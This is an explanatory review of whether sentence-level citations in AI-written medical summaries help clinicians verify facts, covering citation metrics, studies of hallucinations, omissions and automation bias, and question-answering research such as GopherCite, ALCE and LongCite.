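# Sentence-level citations in AI medical summaries: do they help clinicians check the facts?

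## What a sentence-level citation is and what checking it involves

A sentence-level citation links one claim in a text to the sentences in a source that the claim is based on. In medicine, large language models now often write the text. These programs learn to produce fluent prose from a vast body of writing, but they sometimes make statements that have no basis in the material they were given, and readers can't identify these statements from the wording alone. The link lets a doctor, nurse or pharmacist read the original words and decide whether to believe the claim.

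Clinicians see such text in two settings. In one, the model condenses years of notes, letters, scans and laboratory results from a single patient's record into a page or less. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which about 50 users were testing in January 2026, is an assistant of this kind, and its answers link back to the data in the chart. Chart summaries in general are already routine. Epic, a large vendor of record software, said its summary feature was used over 16 million times a month in early 2026.

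In the other setting the source is the medical literature, including clinical guidelines. The best-known product is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with references. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* puts the share of physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care at 39% in 2026, up from 13% in 2024, and the share using it to summarise charts at 28%, up from 12%.

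Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents that seem relevant and the model then writes its answer from them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes OpenEvidence this way. Retrieval gives the model something to cite, but it does not guarantee that the model keeps to the retrieved documents, as Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A developer can also add citations afterwards by searching for the source text that best matches each finished sentence. Such a post-hoc citation shows that the source resembles the sentence, not that the claim came from it.

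The reader's position differs between the settings. A patient's record is finite, and a clinician with enough time could in principle read all of it. Nobody can do that with the literature, and the people asking are often away from home ground. An article on the French-language site iamedicale, *OpenEvidence* (2026), gives a figure from the same study of OpenEvidence users: depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the physician's own field. (Three of that study's authors work for OpenEvidence.)

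### Claims, support and omissions

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. Most later work on whether a source supports a claim relies on a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). In this test, a cited text P supports a statement s if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Computer scientists also call this kind of support entailment.

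The test requires judgment. One of the paper's examples is the answer "he was 25 years old". To understand it, the reader needs to know from the earlier conversation that "he" is George Harrison and that the answer gives his age when his first solo album was released. The cited paragraph contains a birth date and a release date, so the reader must also subtract. Clinical text often requires similar inferences. A reader needs the previous sentence to know what "it" refers to in "It was stopped in March", and may have to calculate a total dose from a body weight in one line and a dose per kilogram in another. Careful readers can disagree about how much inference to allow.

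Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from the test, taking the source as given and leaving its quality to other measures. A claim can therefore be fully supported but false if the source is wrong. A correct textbook fact added by a model is unsupported if it appears nowhere in the patient's notes.

An unsupported claim is one that the source does not back; much of the literature calls it a hallucination. An omission is relevant source information that the summary leaves out. Deciding what is relevant takes clinical judgement. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it is salient and required for safe and effective care.

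Omissions can far outnumber hallucinations in AI-written medical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes, sentence by sentence, with the consultation transcripts. The doctors marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. The notes came from 18 experimental set-ups, some distinctly worse than others, so the totals do not describe any one product. Still, omissions limit how far citations can make a summary safe, because a citation can only be attached to a claim that is in the summary.

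### From a whole document down to a phrase

Citations differ in how much text the reader has to search. The broadest ones link to a whole document. In a Stanford pilot that epocrates describes, each statement in a draft summary linked to its source note, and a hospital note can be several pages long. A passage-level citation links to a paragraph or a similar block. Gao and colleagues split their sources into 100-word passages, partly because people find those easier to verify than entire web pages.

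A sentence-level citation links a sentence in the summary to the matching sentence in the source. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes an interface, tried out with clinicians, in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) argue for going down to the phrase. They distinguish traceable evidence, which lets the reader audit a claim against a specific source, from locatable evidence, which lets the reader immediately see the dose or event rate that matters. They argue that sentence-level links make evidence traceable but still leave the reader some scanning to do.

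A narrower citation can leave out context the reader needs, though. Suppose the highlighted phrase is "apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day" and the next sentence in the note is "Stopped today because of bleeding." A reader who looks only at the highlight will confirm a claim that the note as a whole contradicts. With a link to the full note, the reader would take longer but might notice the contradiction. The click-to-inspect design is a reasonable compromise here because it shows the highlighted sentence with the text around it.

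### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers score citations with two numbers, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined for AI search engines:

- Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their claim.

Both numbers are needed because a system can game one at the expense of the other. Citing every page on the internet for every sentence would give high recall but very low precision, while a system that cited one claim correctly and left the rest uncited would have perfect precision but poor recall. Liu and colleagues also combine precision and recall into a single score, citation F1, which is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum).

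Here is an invented summary of an elderly woman's record, with four claims and five citations. (Apixaban is a drug against blood clots; creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function.)

| Claim in the summary | Cited sentence | Does the citation count? |
|---|---|---|
| She has permanent atrial fibrillation. | Cardiology letter: "Permanent atrial fibrillation." | Yes |
| She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. | Medication list: "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day." | No: right drug, wrong dose |
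| Her creatinine was 140 µmol/L on 3 March. | Laboratory report: "3 March: creatinine 140 µmol/L." | Yes |
| She was in hospital with pneumonia in January. | Discharge letter: "Inpatient 12–17 January with pneumonia." | Yes |
| (the same pneumonia claim) | Clinic note: "Finished doxycycline for pneumonia on 19 January." | No: redundant |

Three of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 3/4. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 3/5. The F1 score is therefore 2/3.

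Two of the citations fail, for different reasons. The medication list supports part of the apixaban claim and contradicts the rest, which Liu and colleagues call partial support. A citation that gives partial support counts only when several citations together establish the whole claim and none of them does so alone. The clinic note also gives partial support, because it confirms pneumonia in January but doesn't mention a hospital. It doesn't count because the discharge letter already establishes the whole claim. If the note had also mentioned the hospital stay, it would have supported the claim by itself, and precision would be 4/5. Gao and colleagues, whose rule gives the same results here, deliberately allow such duplicates. They note that readers may welcome a second source for a critical claim, and give medical advice as an example.

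So far the scores behave sensibly. But the wrong dose is double the right one, for a drug whose main danger is bleeding, and it costs exactly as much as a wrong date would. (Dosing errors do happen in practice. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports a dangerously high drug dose among the mistakes that its researchers found in OpenEvidence.)

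The scores also depend on how the summary is split into claims. We can split the apixaban claim into "she takes apixaban" and "the dose is 5 mg twice a day", and the pneumonia claim into "she had pneumonia in January" and "she was in hospital with it". That makes six claims, five of them supported, and recall rises to 5/6. Chu and colleagues credit a cited sentence if it supports at least one of these smaller claims, so all five citations count and precision is perfect, even though the summary still gives the wrong dose. Comparing scores between papers that split claims differently is therefore risky.

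If the woman's record also contains a severe penicillin allergy that the summary doesn't mention, recall stays at 3/4 and precision at 3/5, because both scores are based only on the claims that the model wrote. Deleting the apixaban claim and its citation would raise recall to 3/3 and precision to 3/4, even though the reader would no longer learn that the patient takes an anticoagulant.

### What the reader has to do

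Checking a cited summary takes five steps: deciding which claim to check, opening the source, judging whether it supports the claim, judging whether the source itself is correct and current, and looking for what is missing. Citations help with some of these steps much more than others.

Parambath and colleagues report that clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect interface wanted to verify only statements that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to influence a decision. That is sensible, but it relies on errors looking odd. If a summary wrongly listed apixaban 5 mg twice a day, the error would not stand out, because that is an ordinary dose. A link beside the claim gives no reason to suspect it and may even reassure the reader. A missing link is more useful for deciding what to check, provided the system leaves unsupported claims unlinked instead of attaching the nearest match.

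The citation helps mainly when the reader opens the source. With a sentence-level link, the reader can find the dose with a click instead of guessing which note contains it and scrolling through it.

Judging support is also faster because the claim and the evidence are side by side, but the reader still has to make the judgement. A reader who looks can compare "5 mg" with "2.5 mg" in a second, but research findings are harder to check. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, separates confirming that a reference exists and contains the stated information from confirming that the model has interpreted it correctly. A physician can do the first by following the link, but the second requires knowing the evidence well enough to notice an overstated finding or an overlooked exclusion criterion. A reader in a hurry may see the right drug name in the highlighted sentence and stop there,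 believing that the source backs the claim. This belief is called perceived support, and it may be mistaken.

A citation shows where a sentence comes from but otherwise does little to help a clinician judge whether the source is reliable. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that notes written by humans contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. If a colleague typed the wrong dose into the medication list last year, a faithful summary will repeat it, and the citation will lead back to the same wrong dose. Similarly, a summary of the literature can accurately cite a superseded guideline or a weak trial. Some vendors now offer a separate tool for assessing sources. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the cited literature with GRADE, a standard framework for judging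 the quality of medical evidence.

For omissions a citation offers no help at all. To discover the missing penicillin allergy the reader must go back to the record without a link to follow, which is the very labour that the summary was supposed to spare. (A clinician who knows that allergies belong in every summary might notice the gap. An unexpected omission has no such protection.)

Links to individual claims also cannot expose errors in how a model uses those claims to reach a recommendation. Ashoo describes an answer in which every citation is legitimate and every statement defensible, but the final recommendation is wrong because the model combined the findings badly or because they do not fit the patient. According to the iamedicale article, the editorial that accompanied the study of OpenEvidence users similarly warns that a reference guarantees neither correct interpretation nor relevance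 to the patient.

Citations could still help in two ways, each of which needs its own evidence. First, they might make the text more accurate, because a model that must point to a sentence for each claim might invent less. Researchers can test this without clinicians by having a model write with and without citations and comparing the accuracy of the results. Second, citations might help readers check the text. Testing this requires an experiment in which people read text containing known errors, some with links and some without. The result that matters is how many errors they reject while still accepting what is right. High citation recall does not show that readers check better, and neither does a survey in which clinicians report more trust, since trust can rise for wrong answers as well as right ones. There is room for improvement, since junior clinicians in one simulation study that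 Ashoo cites detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in AI-generated medical information.

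## How many errors clinicians catch when they review AI drafts

Citations help a reviewer only if clinicians catch more errors with them than without them. Measuring how many errors clinicians catch without citations requires counting the errors in the draft and those that remain after a clinician has reviewed it. Far fewer studies make the second count. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* that most studies have assessed the model's output in isolation.

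### Errors in the drafts

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool in Epic's record software across a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's news article on the study, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), gives the main figures. The researchers collected 706 summaries and built an automated detector that splits each one into small factual statements and flags hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgments on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinated.

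That works out at about 60 statements per summary, seven of them flagged. But the detector's labels differed from the physicians' on about 3% of the 295 statements in the five test summaries. If they differ equally often elsewhere, physicians checking all 671 summaries would have found a rate between 9% and 15%, depending on whether the detector tends to flag too much or too little. That range is uncertain because it is based on only five summaries. The rate also doesn't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones.

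The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which Yesil Science describes as ignoring more than 94% of the record. That figure doesn't measure how much clinical information the tool omitted, because hospital notes repeat each other a great deal. A tool could skip most of them and lose little, but skipping even one could leave out a fact such as a penicillin allergy.

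When the tool generated summaries twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a clinician who has checked one version can't assume that the next one is right. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. The article presents that figure as a sign of distrust, but it looks high given the seven flagged statements per summary.

In an older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits, each from a single note of about 800 words. Emergency residents compared the summaries with the notes and found hallucinations in 42% of summaries, omissions in 47%, and inaccuracies (claims that the note contradicts, counted separately from hallucinations) in 10%. These are shares of summaries with at least one such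 error, whereas the 11.79% from Bodanki and colleagues is a share of statements. At that rate, a summary of 60 statements will almost always contain at least one error, so the newer figure is the worse of the two. This doesn't show that the tools have deteriorated, because Epic's tool had much more to read than one note, and a detector that examines every small statement may flag things that a resident would let pass.

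Some of GPT-4's errors were also artefacts of the study. The researchers used de-identified notes, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations they list were guesses at the missing words. The most dangerous error they found was one of these guesses, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient with migraine had vertigo that was probably due to a stroke. Other hallucinations could happen in any hospital, such as the 11 follow-up appointments with specialists that GPT-4 made up. Most errors were minor. An experienced emergency physician scored their potential for harm at 0.57 on average, on a scale where 7 means potential for death.

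More recent models can do far better on hallucinations. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists the results of Grolleau and colleagues (2026), who found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but omissions in 25. According to TechTarget, the researchers thought physicians could identify the omissions during review. Even if they can, they may not look for them. If other strong models show the same pattern, a growing share of the remaining errors will be omissions, which no citation can point to.

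Doctors' own summaries also contain errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a comparison of 100 hospital stays in which physicians' narratives were as likely as the AI's to contain hallucination-type errors, though the AI's had more omissions and inaccuracies. The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, because a doctor can know things that nobody has yet put in the notes.

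### A trial in a paediatric emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which researchers counted both the errors in AI drafts and the errors that doctors removed. They assigned 153 children being discharged from a paediatric emergency department to two groups. In one group, doctors assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. In the other, an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor reviewed and signed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

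The main purpose was to find out whether families would understand the AI-assisted documents better. They didn't (the difference was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10). The doctors' edits are more informative about oversight:

| What the researchers counted | Total | Doctors acted on | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
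| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Treating each error as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since several errors may have been in the same draft or reviewed by the same doctor.

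Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. That is reassuring about this department and this model, but 58 AI-assisted documents are too few to rule out serious errors in as many as one in twenty.

### Why the wrong abbreviations got through

Yesil attributes the gap to plausibility, because doctors spot claims with no basis in the chart but skim past a false expansion that sounds right. This explanation seems correct but incomplete. The doctor editing the draft has usually just seen the child, so if the draft mentions a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged, the doctor can reject it from memory without opening the record.

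A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be easy to miss when the rest of the sentence is true. For example, a doctor might write "On examination NAD", meaning "nothing abnormal detected", and the model might expand it to "On examination, no acute distress", another meaning of NAD. The doctor expects a bland, reassuring phrase there, and the wrong expansion is one. But the document now describes how the child looked and no longer records that the examination was normal.

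The 18 removals may overstate how many of the 22 additions the doctors recognised as errors, because a doctor who is shortening a draft may delete an unsupported addition as unnecessary without noticing that it is false. In the interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, which concerns tools that turn a recorded consultation into a note, clinicians described condensing drafts that were "too wordy and paragraphy". Such trimming would remove superfluous statements but leave most wrong expansions in place, because the sentences around them are needed.

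The effort of checking probably matters too. People defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. To check an expansion, the doctor has to return to the shorthand and work out what its writer meant. This is quick if the doctor wrote it an hour ago, but it can take a while if the shorthand comes from a nurse or another department.

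Yesil's account doesn't mention source links in the drafts, so the trial can't show whether they help. A missing link could expose an unsupported addition, but doctors already removed most of those. A link from the wrong expansion, "no acute distress", would lead to the letters "NAD" in the note. That might prompt some doctors to think again, but others would take it as confirmation. An automated scorer faces the same ambiguity, since the note does support the expansion for a reader who takes "NAD" to mean that. The errors doctors missed most often in this trial may therefore be among those that citations help with least, though that is a guess.

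The trial's conditions were also rather favourable for reviewers, because an emergency visit is short and the doctor remembers it. Someone reading a summary of a stranger's ten-year record has no such memory, and has to rely on the record or on whether the summary sounds plausible. Links could matter more there because the other ways of checking are much worse.

### Editing and checking

Doctors in the paediatric trial edited 83% of the AI drafts, but most of the wrong abbreviations remained, so the edit rate would make their review look more thorough than it was. Yesil sensibly concludes that hospitals should compare the unedited drafts with the signed documents and look for errors that persist, instead of counting how much doctors change.

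Much editing has nothing to do with accuracy. The clinicians in the interview study also changed drafts to make them sound more professional and less like a transcript. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which analysed the edits themselves, found that clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text under different headings.

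Light editing is also hard to interpret, since it can mean the draft was good or the reader trusted it too much. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied an AI tool at NYU Langone Health in New York, using 100 general medicine admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, so the lighter editing did not mean the drafts were more accurate. The article raises the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

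NYU Langone responded by linking every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. This is a reasonable precaution, but the health system added the links after the study, so the study's results are not evidence that they work. It also plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians will have the tool. The trial can show whether the tool as a whole improves notes or saves time, but not what the links contribute.

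Review seems to make drafts better on average. In the pilot trial by Takayama and colleagues at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 eye doctors wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine started from a template without AI. Specialists who didn't know which group each document came from rated the unedited AI drafts lowest and, in most respects, preferred the edited drafts to the documents written without AI. But a document's overall rating can rise even if a wrong dose remains in it, and the trial doesn't report how many errors the doctors missed.

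Editing can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, described by the urgent-care journal JUCM, raw AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, and the versions physicians had edited scored 4.23. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if human review repaired omissions.

### Detecting errors in medical information and advice

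People often cite two other experiments as evidence that clinicians miss AI errors, but the participants had different tasks from a doctor checking a discharge summary. That doctor can, in principle, settle every factual question by opening the patient's record. A doctor judging a proposed diagnosis has no document that contains the answer and must rely on medical knowledge, perhaps with help from the literature.

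The 15.8% detection rate comes from the first experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters and had to identify hallucinations in medical information generated by GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that 13% of them found no hallucinations, and that detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose. The second finding is troubling for tools like the click-to-inspect interface, which leave readers to check only the statements they consider important, because wanting to be careful about a statement may not make them better at finding its errors.

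The 15.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for discharge summaries, because the participants were junior, the patients were simulated, and Ashoo describes the material as medical information, not as a summary of a patient's record. Interpreting a detection rate also requires a count of false alarms, since a clinician who rejected every statement would detect every hallucination.

The second experiment, a randomised trial that *NEJM AI* published in April 2026, measured how flawed advice affects diagnosis. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional diagnostic resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for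 half of the physicians, and gave the other half recommendations without those errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The outcome was a score for reasoning quality. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, giving findings that support or oppose each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

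Scores may have dropped more in the cases with errors than these averages show. Only three of the six cases contained errors, and the registered plan is to compare scores across cases. If the averages include all six cases, and the flawed advice did not lower scores in the other three, then the drop in the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points. However, the score does not measure how many errors physicians caught, because a physician could reject a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT and still lose points for an incomplete list of next steps.

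All the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This training was not enough to protect these physicians from automation bias. Ashoo takes the results to mean that training made no difference to the bias, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group. Training may have reduced the bias considerably without eliminating it.

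Experience seems to help, according to a radiology study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Results for junior clinicians therefore probably exaggerate the problem for senior ones, but even the very experienced readers misjudged most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

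Telling physicians which advice to doubt can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

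The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light is more interesting for citation design because, unlike an ordinary source link, it directs attention to particular cases. The CORA study tests whether citations help physicians reject wrong answers.

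## Question answering with cited passages: GopherCite, ALCE and what followed

Citations in medical AI tools come from research on general question answering. Between 2022 and 2024, computer scientists worked out how to make a model cite its sources, how to score the citations automatically and how to narrow them from a web page to a sentence. The models from those years are now obsolete, but the methods are still in use and still have many of the same weaknesses.

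### GopherCite: an answer with a quotation (2022)

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. They built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The system sends the question to Google Search and collects the top results.
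2. The model reads the pages one at a time and writes up to 64 candidate answers, each with a claim, a page title and a quotation. The software can restrict the model to exact text from the page while it writes the quotation, so that it can't invent one.
3. A smaller model scores the candidates, and the system picks the best.
4. If even the best score falls below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know".

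The scoring model learned to predict human judgements from about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. Raters chose the better of two answers to the same question. They also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers used the scoring model to pick the best candidate answer and, in some versions, to train the answering model further by rewarding answers with high scores.

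On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers written by people. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, 67% of the model's answers met that standard. Much of this quality came from selecting the best of 64 answers to each question. When the researchers used the same version's first answer to each factual question instead, only 50% were rated plausible and supported.

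Declining to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores raised GopherCite's figures for the rest to about 90% and 80%. A medical summary tool could use a similar score threshold to leave doubtful claims without citations.

Menick and colleagues also warn that a supported answer can be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from models. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A quotation from a patient's record can mislead in the same way. The line "breast cancer at 45" seems to support a claim about the patient, even when it appears under "Family history" and describes a relative.

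The training could do little to discourage quotations that mislead out of context, because the scoring model was given only the quotation, not the page around it. Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotations among the system's limitations. They also note that no short quotation can support some true claims, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Clinical summaries contain many such claims. For example, a clinician can verify that a patient was never anticoagulated only by reading all the notes, unless one of them says so.

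### ALCE: scoring citations by machine (2023)

Menick and colleagues needed paid raters for every evaluation. Gao and colleagues replaced most of that work with software in ALCE, a benchmark that other researchers could rerun. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions with several right answers, such as when the United States broke away from England (it declared independence in 1776, but the peace treaty came in 1783). QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as the films an actor appeared in. ELI5 contains how and why questions from the same Reddit forum that Menick and colleagues used. The system being tested must find passages in Wikipedia or, for ELI5, in a large collection of web pages, and then write an answer that cites them.

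An entailment model called TRUE does the scoring. Given a source text and a statement, it returns 1 if the text supports the statement and 0 if not. Write this verdict as φ(text, statement), and let C be the passages that the system cites for a statement s. The rules are:

- The statement s counts towards citation recall if φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1.
- A passage c in C counts towards citation precision if s has passed the recall test and either φ(c, s) = 1 or φ(C without c, s) = 0.

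The second rule gives credit to a passage if it supports the statement alone or if the other passages don't support the statement without it. TRUE gives only a yes or a no, so it misses partial support. Gao and colleagues say this makes the precision score lower than human raters would give.

ALCE scores the answer's correctness separately from its citation quality because a system that copies the start of the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, even though its answer leaves out much of what the question asks for.

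To test the scorer, Gao and colleagues asked people to judge the same citations. The software's judgements matched theirs 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The average scores were closer, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, average recall was 74.7% when judged by people and 75.3% when judged by the software. The scorer is good enough for comparing systems, but a clinician who relied on it to flag individual unsupported claims would get a wrong result about one time in seven.

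The score also becomes less trustworthy once a system uses it to choose its output. When the researchers generated four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. (On ELI5, most of the gain was real.)

The most useful comparison for medical tools is between two ways of adding citations to ChatGPT's answers. In one, the model was given five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered without any passages, and software then attached the most similar passage to each statement.

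| Dataset | Expected content, reading first | Citation recall, reading first | Expected content, from memory | Citation recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4% | 73.6% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| QAMPARI | 20.8% | 20.5% | 32.9% | 10.0% |
| ELI5 | 12.0% | 51.1% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

"Expected content" is the share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the model's answer (for QAMPARI, five correct items count as full marks). On two of the three datasets, answering from memory gave better answers but much worse citations. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted the model when it read them before answering, while answers from memory were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage. GPT-4's results were not much different, with citation recall of 73.0% on ASQA and 48.5% on ELI5 when it was given 20 passages.

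### An audit of AI search engines (2023)

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations. They sent 1,450 queries to each, and 34 trained crowd workers judged the responses. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The workers also rated how useful each answer seemed:

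| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, and conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. Four search engines are weak evidence for this conclusion. The averages in the table reproduce the correlation, but with only four points, its 95% confidence interval just reaches zero. The differences in usefulness are also small.

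The proposed explanation is plausible, though. Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the other systems did. This makes its citations accurate, but the copied text may not be relevant to the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced statements about biological evolution.

It is safer to conclude that readers cannot detect bad citations from how useful an answer seems. YouChat's citations fully supported only one sentence in nine, yet the workers rated its answers the most useful. They gave these ratings before examining the citations, so they were in the same position as a reader who never clicks on them. Liu and colleagues caution that users may not check the sources of an answer that sounds helpful and confident.

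Checking was also slow. Workers took about four minutes to rate an answer and judge its citations, which is a long time in a clinic. They had to search whole web pages for the evidence.

### From passages to sentences

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, trained models to cite single sentences, or short runs of them, in documents of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Since nobody had a large collection of answers with such citations, they generated one with an existing model, working from coarse to fine:

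1. The model reads a document and writes a question and an answer, without citations.
2. Software finds blocks of 128 tokens that resemble each sentence of the answer, and the model chooses the blocks that support each statement.
3. The model rereads each chosen block together with its neighbours and picks out the supporting sentences.
4. The researchers discard any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

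They trained two small models on the resulting 44,600 examples. On their benchmark of 1,000 questions about long documents, the better model reached a citation F1 of 72.0, against 65.6 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its citations were also shorter, averaging 85 tokens against 220.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge because ALCE's entailment scorer agreed poorly with human judgements on this material. The scorer's kappa was 0.247 for recall and 0.146 for precision, compared with 0.593 and 0.655 for GPT-4o. A scorer that works on Wikipedia passages may therefore fail on other texts, and anyone who uses one on clinical notes should first compare it with clinicians' judgements.

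Even GPT-4o was stricter than people, often because a cited sentence contained a reference, such as "he" or "our method", that the model couldn't resolve. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), most errors on AttributionBench, a test of automatic judges, involve nuanced information that the judge fails to process.

*LongCite* also gives evidence on whether citing makes the text itself more accurate. When the researchers simply asked existing models to answer and cite in one step, correctness usually fell. GPT-4o's score dropped from 78.2 to 69.4 overall, and from 61.3 to 46.0 on summarising government reports, the task most like summarising a patient's record. Claude 3 Sonnet's overall score fell by less than a point.

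Training with citations reversed the effect. The better *LongCite* model scored 71.7, compared with 67.6 for a model trained on the same questions and answers without citations. After comparing responses manually, the researchers concluded that training with citations made the models better at locating evidence and at using the whole document instead of mainly its beginning. The results show that asking for citations doesn't guarantee better text, but they come from 2024 models judged by GPT-4o, so we can't infer from them how citing affects answer quality in a current product.

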